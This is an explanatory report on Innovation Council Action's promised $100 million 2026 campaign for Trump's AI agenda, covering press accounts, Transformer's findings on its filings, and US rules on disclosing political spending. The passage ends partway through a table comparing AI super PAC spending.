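# Innovation Council Action and its $100 million campaign for Trump's AI agenda

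## What is Innovation Council Action, and what did it promise?

Innovation Council Action is an American nonprofit that campaigns for President Donald Trump's policies on artificial intelligence. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, leads the group. At its launch on 29 March 2026, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed it, and the group said it would spend at least $100 million by the end of the year. Much of the press took this to mean $100 million on the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which decided control of Congress.

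On 17 June, the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* that it could find no record of the group spending anything on elections. It did find other activity, including a promotional YouTube video with 15 views. Three days after the midterms, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that the money "never materialized", although by then the group had sponsored a policy event and its director of government affairs had registered as a lobbyist. Whether the group broke a promise depends on what it promised, and reports of the launch differ on that.

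### Nonprofits, PACs and super PACs

The group is a tax-exempt advocacy nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code. It may lobby and advertise on policy without limit, and it may do some election work as long as that is not most of what it does. It does not have to disclose its donors publicly. A political action committee (PAC) registers to raise and spend money on elections. A super PAC is a PAC that may raise and spend unlimited sums and must disclose its donors. It may not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns (SiliconANGLE, *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC*, 2025).

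Large political operations often pair a nonprofit with a super PAC. Leading the Future, a pro-industry super PAC, gets most of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders and the family of OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. In October 2025 it gained an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI. *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (Axios, 2025) called the nonprofit a "dark money" organization, meaning a political spender whose original donors stay hidden. Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI safeguards and has $20 million from the AI company Anthropic, has ties to three super PACs. Innovation Council Action started with the nonprofit, and reporters expected a super PAC to follow.

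### What "Trump's AI agenda" meant in early 2026

The phrase covered policies that the White House had put together since the previous summer, based on the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The government's website for the plan, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists three pillars (innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security) and presents the plan as "a race to achieve global dominance". The rival in that race is China. Infrastructure mostly meant data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI systems run on, and Trump backed several initiatives to speed up their construction.

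The most disputed part of the agenda was its treatment of state laws. Several states, including California and New York, had passed their own AI laws, and the White House wanted federal policy to override such laws, which lawyers call preemption. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to that end. In the Bloomberg report *Group plans $100 million Midterm effort to back Trump AI agenda*, Birnbaum (2026) wrote that the order was meant to help "quash state-level AI safety laws". In March 2026 the White House followed with a National Policy Framework for AI. Sacks oversaw the framework, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of him. A few days after its release, Innovation Council Action promised to campaign for it.

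Sacks and his allies argue that state laws burden AI companies and that the country would stifle its own industry without a single federal framework. The industry's lobby agrees, since companies do not want to follow different rules in different states. Some opponents of federal preemption do not object to it in principle. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead Public First Action, told CNBC in July 2026 that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach" to the problems that state laws address. His group has so far fought attempts to override state laws. Much of the dispute is therefore about what would replace them.

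An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one, but CNBC reported that Republicans there had tried several times and failed. The centerpiece of Trump's AI agenda therefore needed votes that he did not have. An outside group with money could support lawmakers who voted for it and oppose those who did not.

### The launch

Axios broke the story on Sunday 29 March 2026. The New York Times and Fox News reported it the same day, and Bloomberg followed on Monday. The group had incorporated in Utah in 2025, and it had opened a Washington office and had been raising funds since late that year, according to Macias (2026), in *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*, the Fox News report. Neither Macias nor Birnbaum reported how much it had raised. The $100 million was therefore a spending plan rather than confirmed funds, though later articles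 sometimes wrote of a "war chest".

Budowich told Fox News that Trump had built the framework for beating China and that the new organization existed so that the president "doesn't fight that battle alone". Other outlets picked up Budowich's next line: "The cavalry is coming to back up the policymakers who stand with the president". Budowich also threatened that the group would hold accountable those who did not. The statement referred to policymakers, not candidates, and included no sum. The $100 million figure appears in both the Fox and Bloomberg reports, but only in the reporter's own words, not in a quotation.

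Sacks's endorsement was just as general. He predicted that the group would have "a critical role" in promoting Trump's plans for innovation, and added: "we welcome its support at this important juncture". Sacks had been the White House's AI and crypto czar and was moving that month to co-chair the president's council of science advisers. Because he still advised Trump, his "we" signaled to donors and Republican lawmakers that this group, out of several with similar aims, had the administration's blessing.

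Two instruments were to turn the money into pressure. One was the super PAC. The New York Times, in *New Political Group to Push Trump’s A.I. Agenda in Midterms* (2026), wrote that the group was "likely to start" one. (A committee called Innovation Council PAC had existed since October 2025, but the Times wrote of the super PAC as something still to come.)

The other was a scorecard that would grade members of Congress by their support for Trump's AI agenda and help the group choose whom to help and whom to attack. Accounts differ on how far along it was. Macias, citing Axios, wrote that the group "has also developed" a scorecard, but Birnbaum wrote a day later that it was still compiling scorecards. Hoodline's *D.C. Power Players Plot $100 Million War Chest For Trump’s AI Agenda* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of other outlets' reporting and so a weak source, cites the Times as reporting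 that the group would send out questionnaires. In mid-April, Axios's *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) still said the group "plans to use" the scorecard.

It is unclear whether anyone outside the group ever saw the scorecard. Neither Transformer's article in June nor Hashim's in November mentions a published one, though neither set out to look for it. The group could have kept the scorecard private and used it to decide where to spend its own money. That would frighten lawmakers less, since a bad grade does them little harm if voters and donors never hear of it.

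### A hundred million dollars for what?

The reports give roughly the same amount but differ on its purpose and on the date by which the group was to spend it.

| Report | Sum | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, 29 March | at least $100 million | the group's "activities", including advocacy for the White House guidelines and probably a super PAC | "this year" |
| Macias (Fox News), 29 March | more than $100 million | the midterms, for and against candidates | up to the election |
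| Birnbaum (Bloomberg), 30 March | $100 million | promoting the administration's AI agenda | "during this year's midterm elections" |
| Transformer, 17 June | $100 million | promoting Trump's AI agenda | not stated |
| Hashim, 6 November | $100 million | the midterms | up to the election |

As the Times worded it, the group promised a budget, which it would have until 31 December to spend. Salaries, rent, lobbying, policy events and advertisements about state AI laws would all count toward it, as would anything a super PAC spent on candidates. The group could therefore keep its promise while spending only a small part of the money on elections.

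Under the Fox wording, Innovation Council Action promised to spend the money by 3 November on helping some candidates and hurting others. That is a much harder promise to keep, especially for a 501(c)(4) acting alone. If election work has to stay below half of what the nonprofit does, a nonprofit that spent $100 million on elections would need a total budget of more than $200 million. A super PAC that raised money directly from donors would have no such limit, so the Fox version depends heavily on a super PAC that did not yet exist.

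Bloomberg's wording falls somewhere in between. A campaign to promote an agenda "during" the midterms could consist of advertisements that praise Trump's policy without naming a candidate. But Birnbaum also wrote that the scorecards would decide which candidates the group would support or oppose, which suggests a campaign to influence elections.

The Times's version is probably the closest to what the group committed to, because the Times attributed both the sum and its broad purpose to the group's own announcement that Sunday. Macias and Birnbaum gave no such attribution for the sum. The narrower reading still spread quickly. One day after the launch, Hoodline drew on the Times's report but opened with a plan to put at least $100 million "into the 2026 midterms" and repeated the looser "this year" only further down.

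However, readers had reason to take the promise as one about elections. The Times put "in Midterms" in its headline. The scorecard, the expected super PAC and, on any natural reading, the cavalry were all tools for elections. Axios predicted in April that the group "will be a key player in the elections". A fair minimum reading is that the group promised $100 million in 2026 across all its activities, with a substantial but unstated share for the midterms.

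### Why Trump's allies wanted their own group

When Innovation Council Action launched, the AI industry already had a well-funded super PAC, Leading the Future, whose policies were close to Trump's. When Leading the Future began in August 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote that it would align with Sacks's stance on regulation. The trouble was its plan, also reported by Fortune, to back both Democrats and Republicans.

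NBC News reported in October 2025 that the White House was displeased with the industry's donations to Leading the Future; the headline quoted the phrase "slap in the face". According to Transformer, the complaint was that the super PAC took money from some of Trump's major backers, including Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, and spent part of it on Democrats. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, the former Democratic governor of New York. The other, Zac Moffatt, is a Republican operative, so the pairing looks deliberate.

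The White House's grievance seems to have been mostly about loyalty, as it is unclear how much Leading the Future's support for Democrats hurt Republicans. By mid-March 2026 the group had spent roughly equal amounts supporting each party's candidates, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*, a critical investigation of Innovation Council Action. But the Democrats it supported were running in Illinois districts that Republicans had little chance of winning. Leading the Future had also pledged $5 million to help the Republican Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, reportedly to improve its standing with the White House. It also had a practical reason to court both parties. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats, so a law to override state AI rules would have needed some Democratic votes.

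Transformer writes that people saw Innovation Council Action as "a solution to this problem". Popular Information writes that its backers designed it to placate Trump's allies, who wanted AI money to serve only Trump's agenda. The Times also set it apart as "explicitly aligned with the Trump operation".

The timing suggests that this was only part of the motive. Hoodline, again citing the Times, reports that the idea came out of conversations between Sacks and Budowich in the summer of 2025. If so, they were talking before NBC's report appeared and possibly before Leading the Future launched in late August. Budowich didn't leave the White House until September, so they probably did at least some of the planning while both worked for Trump.

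### A party divided over AI rules

Republicans' disagreements about AI complicate Innovation Council Action's effort to reward loyalty to Trump on the issue. In *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a NOTUS reporter found no Republican lawmaker who opposed all AI regulation. In the summer of 2025, the Republican-led Senate overwhelmingly rejected a House proposal to suspend state AI laws. Republicans found it easier to agree on building the infrastructure AI needs. Senator Alan Armstrong of Oklahoma told NOTUS that many in the party were concentrating on power plants, transmission lines and data centers.

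A lawmaker could therefore support half of the agenda. A Republican might vote for every data center bill and still defend their home state's right to regulate chatbots, and the launch reports do not explain how the scorecard would have graded that record. Most Democrats would presumably have scored badly under any method, so the scorecard would have been most useful for distinguishing among Republicans. It would also have threatened Republicans most, especially in primaries, where a challenger with outside money can end a career.

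That kind of pressure failed with Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah. Early in 2026 the White House pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill. He refused, campaigned openly against money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs", and won his race for the state Senate in June, as Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). One state race proves little about the country, but Fiefia won in a heavily Republican state after defying the White House.

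Others on the right had objected earlier. In November 2025, Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* pointed to ABC News reporting on a conservative backlash and Financial Times reporting on Trump-friendly critics of the rush into AI. The administration was also divided. In October 2026, Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that a new White House task force on "super intelligence" would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". These reports don't measure how many of Trump's voters want stricter rules, but they do mean that loyalty to "Trump's AI agenda" had a less settled meaning than the launch statements implied.

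A Quinnipiac poll released the day after the launch found that more than half of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good. Innovation Council Action seems at first to have planned to address such worries directly. Its public website was sparse and consisted largely of White House material, but Popular Information discovered other pages, indexed by Bing, that the group had created and later taken offline. On those pages, the group described concerns about job losses, the energy use of data centers and the safety of AI as "hoaxes".

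Popular Information does not explain why the pages came down. They may have been drafts the group never meant to publish, or someone may have decided that "hoaxes" was the wrong word for fears that many voters, including Republicans, shared. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm had taken a softer position the previous autumn. In television-length advertisements, it told lawmakers that protecting children, jobs and intellectual property required some AI standards, provided those standards let American companies win.

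## What did Transformer find in June 2026?

Veronica Irwin's article for Transformer appeared 80 days after the launch. Irwin had looked through public records on the group "out of curiosity," without a tip, and found three odd filings from the end of April. Searches for spending by the group on elections or online advertising turned up nothing.

### Dissolved for 11 minutes

On 29 April, a month after the launch, Charles Gantt filed to dissolve Innovation Council Action. Eleven minutes later, Gantt filed to revoke the dissolution. According to Irwin, Gantt was an officer and director of the nonprofit and also treasurer of MAGA Inc, which Budowich founded and which was the main super PAC behind Trump's 2024 campaign.

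Irwin does not name the state that received the papers, but it was almost certainly Utah, where the group had incorporated. Utah law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Utah § 16-6a-1404*, lets a nonprofit revoke its dissolution within 120 days, and the nonprofit must generally authorize the revocation in the same way as it authorized the dissolution. A board that had voted to close the group would be unlikely to change its mind in 11 minutes, so someone had more likely submitted the wrong form. The corporation survived, and in November Hashim reported on a recent Utah filing that listed its directors, who no longer included Gantt.

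The next day Gantt closed a political committee with almost the same name, Innovation Council PAC. Gantt may have been told to close the committee and closed the wrong body first, but this is a guess. Corporations dissolve with a state, while federal PACs terminate with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes campaign finance reports. The two forms would be hard to confuse, though, so the mix-up would have had to come earlier, in the instruction or in how Gantt read it.

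Gantt also handles paperwork for other political committees. A March 2026 FEC registration form lists Gantt as treasurer of Thank You for Your Attention to This Matter PAC, care of Bulldog Compliance in Beverly, Massachusetts. Because Gantt files for several committees, there are more chances to make a mistake, and Gantt's name on a document is weak evidence of who made the decision behind it.

### The PAC that never had any money

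Innovation Council PAC was created in October 2025, the month after Budowich left the White House. Irwin connected it to the nonprofit through the PAC's treasurer, Gantt, and its earlier filings, which listed InnovationCouncil.com, the website the nonprofit uses. Gantt filed to terminate the PAC on 30 April, and in mid-June the FEC's records still listed it as defunct.

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists the committee under FEC number C00922815. It shows zero raised, spent and held in cash as of 30 April, the day of the termination filing. It also shows zero independent expenditures as of 10 May, meaning spending that openly urges a vote for or against a candidate and is not coordinated with a campaign. These figures agree with Irwin's account but don't independently confirm it, because both come from the same publication. The FEC number makes the claim easy to check.

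The tracker also classes the committee as a super PAC. In March The New York Times expected the group to start a super PAC, but one with the group's name, its website and one of its officers already existed and had been empty for about five months. The group may have had a different vehicle in mind by then, or reporters may not have known about the first one. Political operatives often register a committee early and decide later whether they need it, so an empty one is not suspicious in itself.

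The group could still spend money on the elections after closing the PAC. The nonprofit could buy campaign advertisements itself or give money to someone else's super PAC, and registering a new super PAC takes little more than a form. Irwin concluded only that the committee was apparently "not set to be a vehicle for that $100m in political spending".

### Where Irwin looked for spending

The strongest part of the article is its search of federal election records. Even a 501(c)(4) has to tell the FEC when it buys campaign advertisements in federal races, and a PAC that receives its money has to disclose the gift. Irwin found neither. A donation from the last few weeks might not yet have appeared in a PAC's reports, but anything large from April probably would have.

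The article is less solid on state elections. It opens by saying that a search of "federal and state government records" found no spending, "as far as we can tell". Every state runs its own disclosure system, and Irwin does not say which ones the search covered. A later, more careful statement covers only federal elections and federal PACs. The search could therefore have missed money for a governor's race, which was a realistic way to spend it, as Leading the Future's pledge in Florida showed.

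Irwin also found no record of the group advertising on Meta or Google. Both companies keep public archives of political advertisements, so a large campaign there in the group's own name would have been hard to miss. The archives do not cover television, radio, mail, text messages or payments to influencers, and a search for the group's name would not find advertisements that another organization had bought with the group's money.

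Innovation Council Action's lack of spending was more striking because many Republican primaries, where the scorecard's threat was strongest, were over by mid-June. By Irwin's count, five other AI super PACs had together spent more than $44 million on the midterms, much of it in primaries. Irwin called it "strange" that Innovation Council Action had not intervened in time.

### Fifteen views

In late April the group posted a YouTube video that praised the achievements of American AI companies and included a clip of Trump. The video had 15 views when Transformer published its article about seven weeks later. Transformer called it a "flop" in the article's subheading.

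The view count is good evidence that the group did not pay to promote this video, since a few hundred dollars of YouTube ads usually buys thousands of views. YouTube ads also run through Google, where Irwin found none from the group. The count also suggests that the group had no following of its own on the site.

The 15 views are poor evidence of how much money the group has. A lobbying operation with $50 million could get as few if nobody managed its YouTube channel. Many organizations use YouTube mainly to store videos that they show elsewhere, and this one was more active on X, where it had recently posted positive news about AI and footage from *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Irwin gives no viewing figures for those posts.

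Still, the video was among the few things the group had visibly made since promising to send in the cavalry, and the group had apparently made no effort to get voters to watch it. That is some evidence that the group's public persuasion campaign had yet to begin, or that the group cared more about members of Congress than about voters.

### The group's reply

Irwin asked the group about the apparent end of the PAC. A spokesperson replied that the reporting on the group's spending and structure "remains accurate, and was never tied to the PAC in question". The spokesperson also attributed the story to the "wishful thinking" of people who had failed to sell it to "more reputable publications". Irwin wrote in the article that nobody had offered Transformer the story.

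The spokesperson's reply addresses only the inference that the end of the PAC meant the end of the $100 million campaign. If the money was never going to pass through the PAC, closing it does not affect the campaign. That is plausible, because the PAC had raised nothing in the months before the launch and the launch reports had not mentioned it. The spokesperson did not dispute that Gantt had closed the PAC, and did not explain what it had been for, even though it used the group's website.

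The claim that the reporting "remains accurate" is ambiguous, because the launch reports disagreed on whether the $100 million was for the midterms or for everything the group did in 2026. The group could stand by "reporting" in general without choosing between them. Still, the spokesperson reaffirmed the spending plan 80 days into the campaign, when they could have said that plans had changed. That makes it harder for the group to argue later that journalists had inflated the promise.

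In its published reply, the group did not say how much money it had raised or spent, whether a new super PAC was coming, or why Gantt had filed to dissolve the nonprofit. Irwin reports asking only about the PAC, so the group may not have been asked about all of these points. But it could easily have rebutted the story, without exposing a donor, by naming one advertisement, one donation or one candidate it had helped.

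### Who publishes Transformer?

The gibe about reputable publications raises a real question, because Transformer's backers are not neutral in the debate over AI. Transformer is a project of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that also pays for journalism fellowships in other newsrooms. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, most of its funding comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety. Transformer also discloses on its site that its editor, Shakeel Hashim, used to be head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI a grave danger. Sacks and his allies want less regulation of AI than most people in that movement do.

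Transformer says it keeps editorial independence from its funders, but critics of effective altruism have still attacked Tarbell. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes the criticism, including an article in the conservative Washington Examiner about the center's fellowship and its donors. Tarbell answered that a strict firewall separates its funding from what its fellows write. That answer concerns fellows placed in other newsrooms, so readers have only Transformer's own assurance that it is independent.

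The funding is a reason to be wary of the article's tone and its choice of details, such as the 15 views. It matters much less for the claims about the filings, because the filings are public. The group also had a strong reason to correct any false claim about them, but it did not dispute those claims in the reply that Transformer printed.

### What could explain the findings?

A clerical error best explains the 11-minute dissolution, but it doesn't explain anything else. Gantt did not reverse the PAC's termination, so it looks deliberate.

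The PAC looks more like a committee that the group had abandoned. Someone set it up in October 2025, before the group had a public profile, and nobody ever put money into it. By April the group was operating publicly through the nonprofit, which could keep donors' names secret in a way a super PAC could not. An unused committee still has to file reports, which is reason enough to close it. But it is unclear what was supposed to replace it. If the group still planned to spend heavily on candidates, it needed another super PAC or a partner that had one, and by mid-June Irwin had found no sign of either.

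The group had certainly spent some money that Irwin's searches would not find, such as the rent on its Washington office. It may also have paid for less visible persuasion. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, identified probable paid campaigns on X going back more than a year. Some had links to the group, though the article did not establish that the group had paid for them. Spending of this sort could plausibly run to a few million dollars, but it is unlikely to have reached tens of millions by June without anyone noticing, since rivals' spending on that scale was showing up in almost every filing.

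Irwin also raised the possibility that the group was waiting for the general election, when it could back whichever Republicans had won their primaries. This would have suited a group that promoted itself as loyal to Trump's party, since it would not have had to attack any Republicans. But it would also have meant giving up the most effective use of the scorecard, which was to threaten Republicans with opposition in their primaries. If the group had spent next to nothing by 17 June, it would have needed to spend more than $700,000 a day to reach $100 million by the election, or about $500,000 a day to reach it by the end of the year. A rich group could manage that, because campaigns spend most heavily in the autumn.

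An empty account in the spring did not rule out later spending by Innovation Council Action, because a group can report nothing for months and then start spending. Fellowship PAC, a super PAC from the cryptocurrency industry, announced in September 2025 that it had more than $100 million committed, then reported $0 at the end of the year. Molly White, who follows the industry's political spending, had begun to wonder whether it was a "bust". In April 2026 the PAC endorsed a slate of Republicans and spent $300,000 on a special election in Georgia. But that is a tiny part of $100 million, and a group may not have received the money it describes as "committed". Fellowship PAC had also kept its committee open, whereas Gantt had just closed the only one known to belong to Innovation Council Action.

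The remaining possibility is that the group never raised the $100 million. It is implausible that it had raised nothing, since it had been fundraising since late 2025 and could afford an office. But it may have raised a few million dollars and hoped that the launch would attract the rest, which fits everything Irwin found. That would explain why the group missed the primaries, didn't promote its video, and defended its plan in its reply without naming a sum. The PAC's lack of donations is only weak evidence, because a donor who wanted to stay anonymous would have given to the nonprofit instead. In June, the public records would have looked the same whether the group was saving $100 million for the autumn or had a nearly empty account. The missed primaries make the nearly empty account somewhat more likely, since a group with $100 million could have spent a few million on them and still had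 almost all of it left for November.

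## How much of the group's spending would public records show?

Public records might show about half of the group's spending, or almost none before 2027. A nonprofit like Innovation Council Action has to report federal campaign advertisements within a day or two, but it could legally spend the whole $100 million on activities it never has to report to the FEC.

### Advertisements about candidates

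The shortest reporting deadlines apply to independent expenditures, the advertisements that openly urge a vote. According to the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5*, a group that isn't a political committee must file a quarterly report once it spends more than $250 in a year on an election. Up to the 20th day before the election, which was 14 October for the midterms, it must also file a report within 48 hours for every $10,000 it spends on a race. After that, it must file one within 24 hours for every $1,000. Each report gives the payee, date, amount and purpose, and the candidate whom the group supported or opposed, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*.

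The deadline for reporting an advertisement is counted from when it reaches the public. A group could reserve $20 million of October airtime in July and not have to report anything to the FEC until the first spot ran. The $10,000 threshold for the faster reports also applies to each race separately, so a group could avoid them by spending just under that amount in each. But even $9,999 in each of the roughly 470 House and Senate races would total less than $5 million, and the quarterly report would still list it.

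A group can also run advertisements that praise or attack a candidate without asking for a vote. Some of these are legally "electioneering communications", which the FEC's *Making electioneering communications* defines as television and radio advertisements that identify a federal candidate, can reach at least 50,000 people in the candidate's district or state, and run within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. A group that spends more than $10,000 a year on them must report within 24 hours of airing.

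For the midterms, the 60 days began on 4 September. The group would not have had to report an August television advertisement thanking a senator by name for backing federal AI rules, unless that state's primary was near. It would have had to report the same advertisement in mid-September. It would not have had to report it at any time if it ran only on YouTube or went out by mail, because the rule covers only broadcast, cable and satellite. Meta's and Google's archives may be the only public record of online advertisements of this kind.

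### Gifts to super PACs, state races and lobbying

A super PAC that took money from the group would have to name it as a donor, since political committees must itemize contributors of more than $200, according to a summary of the statute by PolicyRisk, a website on US law. But committees name donors in their regular monthly or quarterly reports, so a gift made on 1 July to a super PAC that files quarterly might not be disclosed until mid-October. Gifts from the last three weeks of the campaign did not have to appear until early December, so on 6 November Hashim, who found no gifts to PACs, could not have ruled out late ones.

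None of these FEC rules cover candidates for governor or state legislature, which is a significant gap for a group whose main cause is overriding state AI laws.

Federal lobbying is reported separately. The group's director of government affairs registered as a lobbyist in late October, and employers of registered lobbyists report their lobbying costs every quarter, so a first figure should appear in January 2027. It will cover contacts with officials and the work that supports them, but generally not advertisements that ask voters to call their senators.

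### Spending that leaves no prompt trace

The group's spending on salaries, rent, polling and events won't appear in any public record until it files its annual tax return, and then mostly as totals. Spending on policy advertisements that name no candidate isn't reported to the FEC either. Television and radio stations must keep public files on advertisements about national political issues, but a researcher would have to combine many stations' files to see a whole campaign. Spending on such advertising can be large. Axios reported that Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, planned to spend eight figures on it in about half a year.

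Payments to online influencers are even harder to trace. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, tells influencers to label commercial partnerships, for example with "#ad". *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) explains that this guidance doesn't apply to political partnerships, and that the FEC's disclaimer rules usually don't apply to influencers' posts. TikTok bans paid political content, but creators can get around the ban by not mentioning the payment. States can have their own rules. California's campaign regulator investigated posts in which influencers didn't disclose that Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid them, then closed the case without fines.

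If the group paid an influencer to urge a vote for a Senate candidate, it should have to report the payment whether or not the post was labeled, since the FEC's rules on independent expenditures cover even yard signs and T-shirts. It would not have to report paying for a post that praised Trump's AI policy.

### Why the donors stay unnamed

A nonprofit's annual tax return, Form 990, lists large gifts, generally those of $5,000 or more. Under rules in force since 2020, a 501(c)(4) reports the amount of each gift but not the donor's name or address, according to Chung (2025), *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a Congressional Research Service report. The group must keep the names on file in case the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) asks for them.

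The FEC requires nonprofits to name some donors, but they can often avoid naming any. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018) describes how Crossroads GPS, a nonprofit affiliated with a Republican super PAC, reported more than $6 million of independent expenditures in Ohio's 2012 Senate race and named no donors. At the time, the FEC required nonprofits to name only donors who had given specifically for the advertisements in the report. In 2018 a federal court struck down that rule, and the FEC's new guidance extended the requirement to people who gave to influence federal elections more generally. The requirement probably still wouldn't cover a donor who gave to promote AI policy. If the group passed the money to a super PAC, the super PAC would name the group but not the group's donors.

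### How much election work may the group do?

The tax code requires a 501(c)(4) to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, which the Treasury interprets as "primarily". Lobbying can count as social welfare, and the IRS allows it to be a group's main activity. Election work cannot be the main activity because it doesn't count as social welfare.

No statute or regulation puts a number on "primarily". The usual reading, that election work must stay under half of spending, is a convention with some official support. IRS training materials suggested that social welfare should make up at least 51 percent of a group's activity, according to Bond Case Briefs' *EO Training Materials Suggest 51 Percent Threshold for Social Welfare Activity* (2014). Chung writes that besides money, the IRS considers staff and volunteer time, the use of buildings and equipment, and the purpose of each activity. The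 IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013, received a record number of public comments, and never finalized them. Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones.

The IRS does not have to accept a group's own count of its political spending, either. *Determination Letter 202022009* (2020) refused the status to an organization that put its political activity at less than a third of its spending. The IRS put it at about 60 percent of direct spending. Such gaps arise partly because the IRS defines election work more broadly than the FEC does. It considers whether an advertisement names a candidate, approves or disapproves of the candidate's positions, and runs close to an election. An online advertisement in October praising a senator's record on AI could therefore count toward the tax limit without appearing in FEC records.

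Innovation Council Action's scorecard could count as election work. In a 1967 ruling that Chung cites, the IRS denied social welfare status to an organization whose main activity was rating candidates, even though it used nonpartisan criteria. Chung also writes that a group that mainly benefits partisan interests could put its status at risk, which could be a problem for Innovation Council Action because it promises to serve Trump's agenda. The limit on election work may also be below half. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that "exclusively" rules out any substantial purpose other than social welfare, though few cases show whether that differs in practice from the "primarily" test.

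### An example with $100 million

In the hypothetical budget below, the group spends $100 million in 2026 and keeps its election work just under half of that. This assumes the IRS would treat the first three items, which total $49 million, as election work.

| Use of the money | Sum | Where it first appears | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads urging a vote in federal races | $30 million | FEC | within 24 or 48 hours |
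| TV ads from 4 September that name a candidate but don't urge a vote | $4 million | FEC | within 24 hours |
| Gift to a super PAC | $15 million | the super PAC's FEC report | after weeks or months |
| Policy ads on television | $25 million | stations' public files | around the time they air |
| Policy ads on Meta and Google | $10 million | the companies' archives | soon after they run |
| Lobbying | $2 million | federal lobbying register | after each quarter |
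| Staff, rent, polling, events, influencers | $14 million | Form 990 | 2027 |

The FEC's records would eventually show $49 million, most of it within two days. According to the Congressional Research Service, groups and individuals other than political committees reported a total of $197.2 million in independent expenditures in the 2016 elections. The $30 million in the table's first row, the only independent expenditures in this budget, would equal about 15 percent of that.

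The group could also have legally kept the entire $100 million out of the FEC's records. It could have put the $49 million into state races and online advertisements that praised members of Congress without asking for votes. Or it could have done no election work and spent everything on lobbying and policy advertising. State agencies' records, the lobbying register and the advertising archives would have shown some of this spending.

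### The annual tax return

Form 990 is the only public document that would show the group's total income and spending. An attachment, Schedule C, lists how much the group spent on campaign activity, which political organizations it gave money to, and how much each received. A gift to a super PAC would therefore appear there even if everyone had overlooked the super PAC's own report.

A group whose tax year is the calendar year must file by 15 May of the following year and can get an automatic six-month extension, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*. Deadlines that fall on a weekend move to the next business day. The return for 2026 is therefore due on 17 May 2027, or with the extension on 15 November 2027, more than a year after the midterms.

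The group may have filed an earlier return for 2025, because it was reportedly raising money by late that year. That return would have been due on 15 May 2026, or on 16 November with an extension. Press coverage does not seem to have mentioned one by early December, but this does not prove that the group failed to file. The IRS can take months to publish returns, a very small organization may file only a short electronic notice, and the group's tax year may not match the calendar year.

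A reporter does not have to wait for the IRS to release the group's return, because the group must make it public itself. But the penalty for refusing is only $20 a day, up to $10,000 per return. A 2025 return would cover only the months before the launch, but it could show whether large gifts had already arrived when the newspapers reported the $100 million plan.

### What does an empty FEC search prove?

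If the group followed the law, finding no records is strong evidence that it had not bought a significant number of advertisements urging votes in federal races, or television advertisements naming federal candidates close to an election. Until super PACs file their next reports, it is weaker evidence that the group had not given them money.

The FEC is poorly placed to punish a group that ignores the rules. It needs four commissioners to approve enforcement actions but has had only two, and it hasn't met for more than a year and a half, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). More than 300 cases are waiting, and nearly a third are approaching the five-year limit for bringing them. On 1 December a Senate committee advanced two nominees who would restore the quorum. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law stays in force in the meantime,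 that staff keep the agency running, and that the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes. A large unreported campaign would also be hard to hide from the candidates it attacked. The group is therefore unlikely to have run one without filing.

An empty search is weak evidence of the group's total budget, because it would miss everything in the last four rows of the table and any spending on state races. It could also miss a grant to another nonprofit that then bought advertisements in its own name. The FEC might list those advertisements under the other nonprofit, and the connection between the two groups might not become public until the tax returns did.

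Transformer's search in June is therefore much stronger evidence against the promise Fox News described, to spend $100 million on candidates, than against the one The New York Times described, to spend $100 million on the group's "activities". By mid-June the group could have spent half of that activities budget without filing anything with the FEC.

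## How much did other AI groups spend in the 2026 midterms?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races in the 2026 cycle, according to figures from Molly White's tracker reported two days after the election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Innovation Council Action had announced a larger budget of $100 million. If it had spent half of that on federal races, it would have outspent Leading the Future, the largest AI network, by about $12 million.

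| Network | Money raised | Spent by mid-June | Latest spending total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its super PACs | $75.8 million in disclosed receipts | more than $22 million | $37.6 million |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | $80 million, by the nonprofit's own count | $13 million | $26.4 million |
| Meta's committees | more than $65 million | $1.9 million | unclear |

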